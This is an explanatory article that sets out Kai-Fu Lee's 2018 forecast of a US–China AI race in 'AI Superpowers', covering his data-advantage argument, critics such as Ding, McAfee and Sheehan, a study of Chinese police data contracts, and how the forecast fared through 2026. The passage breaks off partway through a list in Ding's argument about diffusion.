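# Kai-Fu Lee's "AI Superpowers": the forecast of a US–China AI race and its critics

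## What the book argued and predicted in 2018

In *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, published in September 2018, the computer scientist turned investor Kai-Fu Lee forecast that China would soon match or even overtake the United States in developing and deploying artificial intelligence (AI). He argued that researchers in North America and Britain had made the great discoveries, that anyone could now use them, and that the remaining work was to build products. For that work, he said, China had more data, hungrier entrepreneurs, enough good engineers and a more helpful government. The later chapters are about the jobs AI may destroy and about Lee's cancer.

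### Lee and the AlphaGo matches

Lee, a native of Taiwan, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 he created Sphinx, the first program to recognize continuous speech, according to UNAM's *AI Superpowers* (2020), reading notes on the book from Mexico's national university. After some years at Apple, he went to Beijing in 1998 to set up a research division for Microsoft, and from 2005 to 2009 he ran Google's operations in China, according to The China Project's *Kai-Fu Lee on artificial intelligence in China*. He then founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm. In a 2018 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he described the firm as "basically investing exclusively in China", with AI as its biggest area. His slides for another talk, *The Era of AI*, put the combined value of the leading AI startups in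 its portfolio at $21 billion in one place and $23 billion in another. Lee therefore had a financial stake in the industry whose success he was forecasting, as well as inside knowledge of it that few of his American readers had.

Lee traces China's enthusiasm for AI to two matches of the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one, and more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese nineteen-year-old whom Lee ranks as the best human player of the time. He calls these matches China's "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that alarmed Americans and led to the founding of NASA. Less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, the Chinese government issued a national AI plan that set benchmarks for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the center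 of global AI innovation by 2030. Investors were already funding Chinese AI. Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* covers a talk in which Lee said that China received 48% of the world's venture capital for AI in a single year, against 38% for the United States.

### The argument, step by step

Lee's case depends on how deep learning works. Deep learning trains a neural network (many layers of simple calculations) on examples labeled with the right answer, adjusting the numbers in the network until its outputs fit the answers. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee used loans to show how this differs from older methods. An engineer once had to decide that income matters to a loan and hair color does not, whereas a deep network can take in everything, even the battery level of the applicant's phone, which correlates slightly with repayment. Nobody could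 detect such a faint link in a few hundred loans, but with enough loans the network can find hundreds or thousands of such links. Lee (2018) writes in *The Four Waves of A.I.* that together they outperform even very experienced humans. The method works only in one well-defined domain at a time, with a goal that someone can measure.

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

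1. AI has moved from discovery to implementation. The methods are public, and applying them now matters more than inventing new ones.
2. Applying them takes data, engineers and computing power. Once a firm has competent engineers and enough computing power, the quantity of data decides whose product is better.
3. China has more data than the United States, and it also has the entrepreneurs, the engineers and the government to make use of it.
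4. So China will match or overtake the United States in putting AI to use.

Lee calls the new period the *age of implementation* and supports the idea mostly with history. He counts deep learning as the only true breakthrough in sixty years of AI research, and regards the AI news of 2018 (programs that diagnose disease, approve loans or steer cars) as applications of it to new problems. He borrows a comparison with electricity from Andrew Ng, another AI researcher turned entrepreneur. After scientists had understood electricity, far more people, with no great scientific gifts, made money by using it to light rooms and power trains.

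In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Lee writes that technical talent, past a certain threshold, "begins to show diminishing returns", and that beyond it "data makes all the difference". At that point, Lee argues, an average engineer with far more data can beat a world-leading expert with less. He calls this a move from the age of expertise to the age of data. Lee lists computing power, or *compute*, among the things every AI project needs, but leaves it out of the four building blocks he uses to compare the US and China. SuperSummary's *AI Superpowers*, a study guide, quotes the four from his fourth chapter: abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. According to UNAM, Lee thought of computing power as cheap and plentiful, so neither country could gain an edge from it.

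### How data becomes an advantage

Lee's argument centers on a feedback loop between data and product quality. When people use an app, everything they tap, buy or skip becomes a labeled example at no extra cost to the firm. Engineers train the firm's model on these examples, which makes the product better at predicting what people want. The better product attracts more users, who generate more data and bring in revenue to pay for more scientists and machines, which improves the product further. In an interview for BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, Lee said that this cycle makes it increasingly hard for newcomers to get established, and that AI therefore tends toward a winner-take-all market.

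This loop explains why big firms stay big. In the same interview, Lee extends the argument to countries, saying that Americans use Facebook, Chinese people use WeChat, and nobody pools their data. A country with more people, more data and more lenient rules on its use therefore gives its own firms a head start in the loop. This is the *data advantage*, the claim that China's larger stock of user data gives its firms better AI. Lee's slogan is that China is the Saudi Arabia of data.

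At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee estimated that a Chinese firm has three to four times as many users as an American one and collects three to four times as much data about each. Together these give a 9- to 16-fold advantage in data, which he rounded to ten. In his slides, the gap between the countries ranges from threefold to three-hundredfold, depending on whether one counts mobile internet users, food deliveries, mobile payments or shared bike rides.

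In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interviewer asked Lee whether Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had more data than Google. Lee answered that Google probably had more users because it is international. But he said Google's data from Estonia may not help its work in India, and it may be better to have rich data from one population with the same language, habits and ways of paying. The threefold lead in users compares China's home market with America's, so against a global firm Lee's argument depends mostly on how much a company knows about each person. Critics soon disputed both the advantage in user numbers and the advantage in data about each user.

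WeChat is Lee's main example of such depth. It began as a messaging app, and by 2018 people in China were using it to pay for groceries, book doctors' appointments, rent bicycles and pay taxes. By Lee's account, the average Chinese internet user spent half of their online time in it. Tencent could see a large part of a person's day, while an American firm might see only their searches or friendships. Tencent's view included what Lee calls "oceans of new data about the real world" (quoted in Coyne, 2020, *China's oceans of everyday data*).

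The food delivery company Meituan gets such data by doing physical work. Its founder, Wang Xing, had earlier copied Facebook, Twitter and Groupon. In an interview with Elstrom in *The race for AI supremacy*, Lee contrasted Meituan with American platforms that prefer to stay "light", taking a fee through their software and leaving the ground-level work to others. Wang hired tens of thousands of couriers and managed them closely enough to bring hot food in 20 or 30 minutes, at a delivery cost of well under a dollar an order. Lee calls this "going heavy". A company that runs its own couriers can record how long the kitchen took, which route was fastest and when the customer opened the door, and train its dispatching software on all of it, while a software-only rival has just a record of the order. The economist Preston McAfee, in *Review of AI Superpowers*, lists among the book's central claims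 that vertical integration yields data that Silicon Valley's lean startups never collect.

### Entrepreneurs, engineers and the state

Lee thinks competition in the Chinese market prepared founders for that sort of work. In the early years they copied American products and then one another's. A good idea was no protection against competitors, so the founders who survived were those who worked longest and improved fastest. Lee calls them gladiators and acknowledges that they used dirty tricks.

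Lee divides the world's AI talent into perhaps a thousand "super experts", a hundred thousand regular experts and a million "mini-experts". Americans outnumber Chinese ten to one among the super experts, but he believes China has more people at the lower levels, partly because Chinese students rush into whichever field pays best. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that China is "fully equipped with engineers to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI". Those engineers are enough if the premise about the threshold of talent holds.

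Lee said that China's central government "sets a tone" and local governments then try different things with their own money. He wanted to correct the picture of Beijing handing out a trillion dollars. His example is an earlier campaign for mass entrepreneurship, under which cities set up incubators, startup accelerators and "guiding funds" (public money placed in private venture funds). He judged that the guiding funds did quite well and most of the accelerators did not. The campaign also changed attitudes. Lee recalled having to wine and dine recruits' fiancées, parents and grandparents to persuade them that a startup was a respectable place to work, and within five years he no longer had to. He described the AI plan of July 2017 in much the same way. As far as he knew, it came with no central funding, but banks that had read it became more willing to buy AI software, and the companies in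 his portfolio sold more.

Governments also build infrastructure for new technology and sometimes hold off on regulating it. Zhejiang province built a highway with sensors that communicate with cars, and other authorities planned two-level roads to separate self-driving vehicles from pedestrians or human drivers. Regulators let Alibaba and Tencent enter the payments business before the rules were settled. Lee calls this attitude "techno-utilitarian", meaning that governments let a technology into use first and correct problems as they appear.

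Lee considers the money lost on failed accelerators and idle technology parks an acceptable cost. In a passage quoted by SuperSummary, he writes that American politics "aggressively punishes missteps or waste in funding technological upgrades", while the Chinese approach rewards officials for investing early. He argues that if implementation depends on speed, a government that acts now and wastes some money will do better than one that spends carefully and acts late. Lee supports this argument with cases but does not calculate how much money was wasted.

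### The four waves and their ratios

Lee sorts AI applications into *four waves*, which started at different times but overlap. For each wave, he estimates the balance between the United States and China in 2018 and predicts it for five years later. *The Four Waves Of AI* (Brown, 2021), an article on a venture capital firm's blog, reports all of these figures except the 2018 balance for business AI, where Brown says only that the United States is far ahead. Each pair below lists the United States first.

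| Wave | What it covers | US–China, 2018 | US–China, five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommendations, advertising and news feeds that learn from clicks and purchases | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | Loans, insurance, fraud detection and diagnosis from records that organizations already hold | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | Speech and face recognition, cameras and other sensors | 40–60 | 20–80 |
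| Autonomous AI | Self-driving vehicles, drones and robots | 90–10 | 50–50 |

Lee's own words support part of this. Mises Wire's hostile review, *Artificial Intelligence and Super-Powered Economic Errors*, quotes the book's sentence on business AI, which supplies the missing 90–10 figure and confirms the 70–30 one. In a June 2018 interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, Lee called the contest in autonomous AI "50-50" and expected China to lead in perception. But he also said that the United States clearly led in internet AI, with Chinese companies catching up, whereas the book rates the two countries as level.

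Lee's reasons differ from wave to wave. In internet AI, he credits China's data advantage. In perception AI, he adds China's strength in hardware and its citizens' greater willingness to trade privacy for convenience and security. He favors the United States in business AI because Chinese organizations in most fields had not yet fully digitized or structured their data, so China's large population was of little help. He made an exception for areas such as healthcare, telling the McKinsey Global Institute that easier access to data might be moving Chinese companies ahead. For vehicles and robots, he considers American technology better but expects Chinese policy to give China an advantage. He argues that American truckers lobby against highway tests while China builds highways for autonomous vehicles, and that whoever launches first collects the driving data.

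The table's forecast is milder than the book's title suggests. Lee predicts that by 2023 China will lead in two waves, draw level in one and remain well behind in business AI. The simple average of the four Chinese shares, which Lee does not calculate, rises from 32.5 to 55. The numbers are his personal judgment, and McAfee complains that no data support them, but Lee does at least give a date for his forecast.

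Other sources give different timelines. In the slides, China catches up in five years. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, took the book to mean that China would overtake the United States within a decade, while NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reports Lee as saying it might take as little as two years. Lee told Elstrom that China had already "more or less caught up". For the longer run, he relied on an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with $7 trillion of it in China and $3.7 trillion in the United States.

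### What Lee granted to the United States

Lee accepted that the United States led in research. He attributed this to its universities, which attract gifted students from around the world, many of whom stay. He told McKinsey that no other country could easily reproduce this in less than 30 or 40 years, provided the United States kept giving its graduates visas.

Lee's forecast depended on the assumption that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, which he told the Council on Foreign Relations "may very well be wrong". He reasoned that since there had been one breakthrough in six decades, another within ten years was possible, but he would not say how likely. He was more confident that machines would not reach human-level intelligence within twenty years, so his forecast concerns narrow AI, which does one task in one domain. If a new method dramatically improved some kind of learning, he expected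 the United States to lead again, and he advised Americans to spend more on fundamental research that might produce one.

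## The first objections: data, research and state support, 2018 to 2021

The idea that data would let China overtake the United States in AI was older than Lee's book. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, regarded data as the "primary means of production" in AI and thought China's lead in it would make up for its weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2018, six months before the book came out, Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, quantified Lu's argument in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018). Drawing on his own translations of Chinese policy texts, he concluded that China had about half of America's AI capability.

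### The AI Potential Index

Ding divides AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he looks for figures that give a country's share of the world total, and averages them if he has several. The average of the four scores is the *AI Potential Index*, an estimate of a country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
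|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; startup funding, 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

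China leads only in data. How much would that lead have to count for China to draw level? Let data weigh *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. The other three scores add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the two countries are equal when

20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

and *w* is about 5.2. Data would then carry nearly two-thirds of the total weight. Ding's own phrase is "over four times". He multiplies the data score by a factor *x*, divides the other scores by *x*, and gets 2.29 for *x*. He then reasons that more than two times more than two is more than four. The exact ratio is *x* squared, which is again about 5.2.

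Nobody knows the right weight, and Ding cites a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely about how much each input matters. Lee's claim also differs in form from Lu's, because Lee thinks data becomes decisive once a country has enough engineers and computing power. An index that adds up four scores cannot represent such a threshold. If Lee is right about the threshold, and China is above it, much of the American lead in researchers and chips is surplus. Still, the calculation shows that anyone who calls data decisive must either accept a large weight for it or explain why adding up the scores is the wrong method.

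The data score is the weakest figure in the index, as Ding more or less admits. He found Chinese estimates that the country would hold 20% of the world's data by 2020 and 30% by 2030, but nothing comparable for the United States, so he used the number of mobile users instead. The American figure, 416.7 million, is larger than the country's population because the World Bank series behind it counts subscriptions. This measure leaves out everyone abroad who uses Google or Facebook. It also omits the quality of the data, which probably makes China's score too high, and how much a firm learns about each user, which probably makes it too low.

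The result is very sensitive to this choice. If China's share were ten times America's, as Lee estimated, China would score 55 instead of 20, the weight needed for parity would fall from 5.2 to about 1.5, and Lu's position would look quite reasonable. If the two countries had equal amounts of data, no weight would produce parity. So the dispute depends at least as much on how to measure data as on how important data is.

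Ding's commercial score has a similar problem. The index averages China's share of companies with two very different funding figures, 6.6% of the world's AI investment from 2012 to 2016 and 48% of startup funding in 2017. Ding called the whole index a first cut. In 2019 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, he compared the countries by scientific inputs and outputs, by layers of the industry from foundations to applications, and by fields such as computer vision. He said China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI technology. The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, published in August 2019, compared them on six categories of measures and also put the United States ahead.

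### Objections to the oil comparison

In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their November 2018 review of Lee's book for *Foreign Affairs*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding argued that data is less interchangeable than oil, because a data set mostly helps with questions about the thing it records. They accepted that China had more data, since it had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined. Chinese firms would be hard to beat at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want, and footage from street cameras would help them recognize faces. But the reviewers saw little reason to expect these advantages to carry over to, say, the military balance, and complained that Lee hardly discusses why they should.

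The reviewers also doubted that Chinese firms could use all the data they had. Insiders at Tencent had revealed that the company struggled to combine data from its departments, partly for technical reasons and partly because of bureaucracy. This weakens Lee's case, because his best example of rich data is Tencent's WeChat. But the reviewers do not say how bad the problem was, and a company can reorganize its databases, so the objection is stronger for 2018 than for the long run. The reviewers also cited Andrew Ng, from whom Lee took the comparison of AI to electricity. Ng had called big data overhyped because many problems never produce large data sets.

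McAfee challenged Lee's figures for mobile payments. Chinese consumers made at least a hundred times as many phone payments as Americans, but largely because so many of them couldn't get a credit card. Americans pay by card, card companies also keep records, and Visa's transactions were similar in scale to WeChat Pay's. McAfee judged China's advantage in financial data to be modest or nonexistent. This seems right as a reply to Lee's ratios, but it is less convincing about the depth of the data. Visa records what a person spent and where, while Tencent could in principle connect a payment to related messages and bookings. McAfee had worked for Yahoo, Google and Microsoft and also advised a research institute that Alibaba created, so he had ties to companies in both countries.

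He argues more generally that data loses value at very different speeds. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge that someone labeled fifty years ago is nearly as useful for training as one from today. Last year's search for pickup trucks is little help in predicting what the same person wants now, and a click on a news story is stale within a day. McAfee agrees with Lee about web search, where people keep looking for new things and the company with the larger flow of queries spots them first. He thinks a shortage of data less often limits products that classify photographs or handle customer complaints. A big archive may therefore be worth less than its size suggests, but the large daily flow of data from China's many users can still be worth a lot.

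McAfee also disputed what "going heavy" achieves. A food delivery company that connects restaurants with households has created a market, and markets are hard to dislodge because buyers go where the sellers are. The company would have that advantage even without its data. Couriers were also much cheaper in Beijing than in Los Angeles, so an American firm that stayed out of deliveries may have judged the costs correctly. And if the Chinese market is as peculiar as Lee says when he explains why Western firms failed there, data from it should be almost useless elsewhere.

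Matt Sheehan brought some order to these complaints in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), a paper from the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago. He compares data to labor. A country with many workers also needs them to have the right skills and to be able to move to where the work is. Sheehan divides data into five dimensions:

- *Quantity* is the number of users and examples. WeChat had 1.1 billion users, nearly all of them Chinese, and Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world.
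- *Depth* is how many sides of a person's behavior a company records. Chinese firms were ahead because people there ran so much of their offline life through a phone.
- *Quality* covers accuracy and storage. American hospitals, companies and government offices had digitized far more of their records, and their records were more reliable.
- *Diversity* is the range of people and situations in the data. A program trained on a billion Chinese faces may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway.
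- *Access* is whether firms can get at data that others hold. Chinese cities shared camera and traffic data with private companies on a scale that American cities did not.

The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* rates the two countries as tied on quantity, with China ahead on depth and access and the United States ahead on quality and diversity. Sheehan calls these judgments fairly subjective and measures hardly any of them. Still, his treatment of quantity improves on the *Foreign Affairs* review, which had conceded quantity to China by counting only people inside China. When asked about Google's foreign users, Lee answered by pointing to depth, which gives up the slogan about sheer volume.

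Some points in Sheehan's list favor Lee more than the score suggests. Chinese firms had deep data on people as different as Shanghai's rich and the farmers of Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, and this range might help them sell in Indonesia or India. TikTok was already winning users abroad. On access, Sheehan thought people overrated China's cameras, many of which had no AI and weren't connected to a larger system. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reports a related point that Ding made to Fortune, comparing China's much-discussed database of over a billion faces with the FBI's, which had more than 640 million. Ding also thought that Westerners confused privacy from the state with privacy from companies. Chinese consumers might have little protection from the state and still object when companies were careless with their data. His 2018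 report had already warned that a new data protection law could end the lax rules on which firms relied.

### Whether discovery was over

Lee's argument depends on most of the great discoveries having already been made, because he grants that Americans are better at making them. Zwetsloot and colleagues denied that deep learning was a single breakthrough. Researchers had laid its foundations decades earlier, and others had since improved it through many small and medium-sized innovations, helped by faster hardware and larger data sets. Such innovations were still appearing in 2018, so laboratories that did fundamental research would keep moving ahead of entrepreneurs who only applied what was known.

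This is a good objection to Lee's history, but whether it damages his forecast depends on how fast new methods spread. Ding wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere. If they could, a steady stream of published American improvements would reach Chinese products soon afterward. The objection therefore weakens the forecast only if something slows that spread, such as laboratories keeping their methods secret or methods that only people with long experience can get to work. Ding reported that about half of American AI researchers had worked in the field for more than ten years, compared with a quarter of Chinese ones, and that the United States had about 78,700 experts to China's 39,200.

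China was narrowing the gap with the United States in AI research. Its share of presentations at the AI conference that Ding used rose from 12% in 2010 to 20.5% in 2015, while the American share fell from 55% to 48%. By 2014 China had also passed the United States in the volume of AI research, but Ding cautioned in the Fortune interview that researchers outside China cited American papers and patents more often than Chinese ones. He was equally wary of counts of Chinese AI workers, because there was no agreed definition of an AI worker and some of those counted had only technical certificates.

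Sheehan also suggested that new methods might reduce the need for human data altogether, which would weaken Lee's argument more. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from simulated games it generated itself. If such methods spread, Sheehan wrote, data would lose value relative to advanced chips and research talent. Helen Toner, one of the *Foreign Affairs* reviewers, had made a similar point to Ding for his report, suggesting that robots, for instance, might train in simulation.

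Lee's critics found the widest gap in chips, which his comparison leaves out. Ding reported that China's factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits. China depended especially on foreign graphics processors (GPUs), the best chips for training AI. A Microsoft researcher called them "the real weapon" and said one speech project would have taken four years longer without them. In June 2017 China had 159 top-ranked supercomputers, almost as many as America's 168, but Ding was unsure how useful they would be for AI. He thought catching up in AI hardware might take a long time "if it happens at all". The commission he testified before reached a similar view in its 2019 report, which, according to TechNode (2019), described China as rich in data and quick to apply AI, but weak in chipmaking and short of talent.

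McAfee doubted the age of implementation for a different reason. The AI services that worked well in 2018, such as search, advertising and customer chat, were those where mistakes did little harm. But a car that misreads a road sign can kill someone, and vandals can exploit the optical illusions that fool neural networks. Email companies had been fighting spammers with AI for years, and each improvement in the filters had brought cleverer spam. If known methods were not yet good enough for dangerous tasks, even large numbers of competent engineers could not simply apply them there.

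### Rough competition and state money

McAfee was less impressed than Lee by the Chinese entrepreneurs Lee called gladiators. He argued that people who succeed by fraud keep committing it, and cited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He also argued that if this kind of competition produced better companies, Chinese internet firms should have done well in countries like Indonesia or Egypt, where neither they nor their American rivals had a home advantage. Mostly they had not, while Google, Facebook and Uber had done well nearly everywhere except China. This seemed to McAfee more like the result of Chinese protectionism than of superior entrepreneurs.

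The test is fair, though the companies Lee admired had grown up serving customers at home and some had barely tried to expand abroad. McAfee did accept Lee's defense of copying as a stage of development, since people had once sneered at Japanese cars and cameras too.

Zwetsloot and colleagues objected that Lee was too impressed by the Chinese state's large plans. China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, which other analysts had cited as proof that Beijing could build up a strategic industry, had invested $12 billion since it began in 2014. Samsung's chip division alone had spent nearly $27 billion on plant and equipment in 2017. The reviewers added that state money can do harm even when it does arrive, because officials have used big science projects to move funds from good laboratories to well-connected ones.

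According to Ding's report, none of 911 guiding funds had yet made a successful exit, meaning a profitable sale of its stake in a company. Lee thought the funds had done quite well, and the lack of exits is only limited evidence against his view, because many funds were young and venture investments take years to pay off. Other figures support Lee. 69% of Chinese AI companies had received investment, against 51% of American ones, and Chinese startups got their first outside money after about ten months, against fifteen for American startups. Money was evidently reaching founders quickly, but neither Lee nor his critics could say whether it was reaching the right ones.

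Lee and his critics were closer on state support than the tone of the reviews suggests. Lee expected waste but thought the speed was worth it. McAfee partly agreed, noting that China had built a vast high-speed rail network in about five years and that economists probably underrate the value of such speed. But he also pointed to China's idle steel mills and empty planned cities, and he thought history favored free-enterprise democracies in the long run.

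### Police data and facial recognition

Until then, the argument had relied on anecdotes, ratios and rough indices. The best evidence for Lee's side came from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), in which the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman examined whether Chinese firms that got access to government data went on to produce more commercial software.

They studied facial recognition. When a police department hires a firm to identify people on its cameras, the firm gets large amounts of video. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system able to store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. A firm can train a program on such material and then adapt it for commercial clients, such as shops that want to follow customers around the store. But a contract might also hurt the firm's commercial business by tying up its engineers, so it was not obvious in advance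 whether the overall effect would be positive or negative.

Simply comparing firms with and without police contracts would be misleading, because better firms win more contracts, and contracts bring money, reputation and connections as well as data. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms that all had contracts with public security agencies. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had an above-median number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per person when the agency awarded it, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Of the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 had a data-rich one and 532 a data-scarce one. The economists counted each firm's commercial software releases in a government register before and after that contract, and took the difference between the two groups:

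effect of data = (change in releases after a data-rich contract) − (change in releases after a data-scarce contract)

They also allowed for fixed differences between firms and for trends common to the whole industry.

After three years, firms with data-rich police contracts had released an estimated 1.9 more commercial products than they would have with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% over their level before the contract (95% confidence interval: roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products). They also produced an extra 2.9 government software products, an increase of 51.9%, so serving the state did not crowd out their commercial work. Firms with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products over the same period, so the extra 1.9 is about a quarter of the total rise among data-rich firms.

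The contracts were not awarded at random, and firms that won data-rich ones were older, better funded and already more productive than firms that won other contracts. But the two groups had been on similar paths before their contracts, and the result held when the economists controlled for earlier productivity, left out Beijing and Shanghai, dropped firms working in their home province, or counted only major releases. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, a discussion of the study, the outside economist Bombardini (2021) called it creative and important and praised its data collection.

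Some weaknesses are harder to fix. The economists did not directly observe how much data a firm received, so they used cameras per person as a proxy. They sorted software into commercial and government products with a neural network whose median accuracy was only 72%. They counted products but could not observe profits. They also note that giving data to selected firms might discourage others from entering, in which case the industry would gain less than the favored firms did.

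The study supports Lee's claim that more data leads to more products, in a field where he already rated China ahead. It also supports his view that the Chinese state can help AI firms without directly funding their research. It does not test the loop between users and products, on which most of his argument depends, because the data came from police cameras rather than app users. Other industries could not easily copy the arrangement either. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) notes that institutional and technical obstacles still kept Chinese agencies in most sectors from sharing data efficiently with private companies. Because Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese firms only with other Chinese firms, their result cannot show how much police data helped China relative to the United States.

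## How the forecast fared, 2021 to 2026

By July 2021 Lee thought his forecast was coming true. In Caixin's *Five Ways AI Will Put China Ahead* (2021), the edited text of a speech, he recalled predicting that China's AI would catch up with America's around 2023 in "realizing industrial value". He described progress in each of his four waves: Meituan and TikTok's owner ByteDance had grown enormous, AI was getting results in finance and insurance, machines had overtaken people at recognizing faces, and automation had become one of the hottest fields.

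The forecast was about the balance between China and the United States, but none of these examples compares the two. A similar list could be made for the United States, with Google and Visa on it. Lee's reasons had also shifted a little. He now put Chinese talent first and data second, alongside business models, and he mentioned "hard technology bottlenecks" without naming them.

### What went wrong before 2023

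Beijing was already cracking down on its internet companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April, and in early July 2021, two weeks before Lee's article came out, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi over its handling of personal data. They fined Meituan about $530 million in October 2021, and in November a personal information law took effect, the kind Ding had warned about in 2018. Lee had praised officials for letting new technology in first and correcting problems later. These corrections hit the companies with the most user data. It is hard to say how much they slowed the companies' AI work, because that work was about to change.

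In October 2022 the US government introduced export controls that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Lee had treated computing power as cheap and plentiful, but it stopped being either for Chinese firms. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In a Bloomberg interview carried by Fortune (2024), Lee said that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough to give Chinese users the ChatGPT moment that Americans had had 17 months earlier. In September 2024, according to NBC DFW, he put the best Chinese language models six to nine months behind the American ones and the weaker ones about fifteen months behind. On Lee's own evidence, then, China had not caught up by 2023 in the AI product that mattered most.

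Lee joined the race in March 2023, when he founded 01.AI (pronounced "zero one") to build language models for China, fearing that Chinese businesses would fall far behind without them. An early 2025 profile in The Wire China reports that the company had raised $300 million from Alibaba and others and had to make do with Chinese-made chips, which Lee called "not fun". It later moved away from competing with the biggest laboratories. In November 2026, 新华网's *新华访谈丨对话李开复*, an interview by China's state news agency, described 01.AI as a Hangzhou-based company that helps traditional businesses adopt AI. This work falls under business AI, the wave of AI in which Lee's book gave China its weakest prospects.

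The Wire China's profile was harsh about the forecast. It cited an estimate that China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and about as big as Britain's, and quoted Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, who called the prediction of Chinese leadership "premature". The profile does not mention DeepSeek, a startup that soon cast doubt on this criticism.

### What language models did to the data premise

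A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The text already contains the right answer, so this training doesn't require human labels or records of what people buy. It can use books, websites and computer code, most of which a laboratory in any country can collect. Much of this material is in English. OpenAI reported that English made up about 93% of the words in the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model.

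Compute then becomes the limit. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations needed to train such a model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Suppose a laboratory has ten times as much text as its rival but the same chips. To use all of it once, it must train a model a tenth as large. Lee's tenfold estimate of China's data advantage would therefore have been worth little without ten times the compute, even if the data had been of the right kind.

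Most of the user data that Lee counted as China's advantage was the wrong kind. Records of noodle orders help predict future orders, but they are of very little use for training a model to write software or prove a theorem. Zwetsloot and colleagues had raised this objection in 2018. Lee's feedback loop, in which user data improves a product and so attracts more users, still worked in recommendations and advertising. It may even work for chatbots, since companies can learn from conversations, but then the early advantage goes to the company with the most chatbot users, which was OpenAI at first.

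Lee had said his forecast might not hold if a "deep learning 2.0" arrived, but it is debatable whether language models count as one. They are still deep networks, and Google researchers had published the transformer, the design they are built on, in June 2017, more than a year before the book. Lee missed how far a known method would go once companies spent enough on compute, even though his theory was about implementation.

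The economist Stephen Roach, who had invited Lee to speak to his class at Yale, argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that China also faced a dilemma, because language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which its government restricts. His argument has some merit. Chinese firms need official permission before they launch a model, and draft rules of April 2023 would have required them to verify the truth of their training data, which is close to impossible for text scraped from the internet. But the government later relaxed some of those provisions, and censorship affects what a model may tell the public about politics much more than whether it can write code. The capabilities of the Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against a strong version of Roach's argument.

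### Ding's argument about diffusion

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding challenges Lee's belief that China is better at putting inventions to use, which the objections so far have not disputed. He distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new advances, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them throughout the economy. He agrees with Lee that diffusion matters more, but thinks China is worse at it.

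The argument starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which keeps improving, finds uses in many industries, and pays off only when those industries make changes of their own. Factories had to rearrange their machines before electric power made them much more productive. In Ding's account, the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 because it adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry, not because it dominated the most important inventions in electricity or chemicals. If AI is this kind of technology, its use in ordinary factories and offices is a much better measure of China's progress than the success of a few brilliant companies in Beijing and Shenzhen.

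By that standard China's record looks poor. Ding grants that the country spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly, but he regards these as exceptions:

- In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Small firms are likely to get their AI through the cloud.
- In 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve how they work.
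- On an international index of access to and use of information technology, China ranked 83rd, 67 places below the United States.
- China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its companies and universities wrote far fewer AI papers together.

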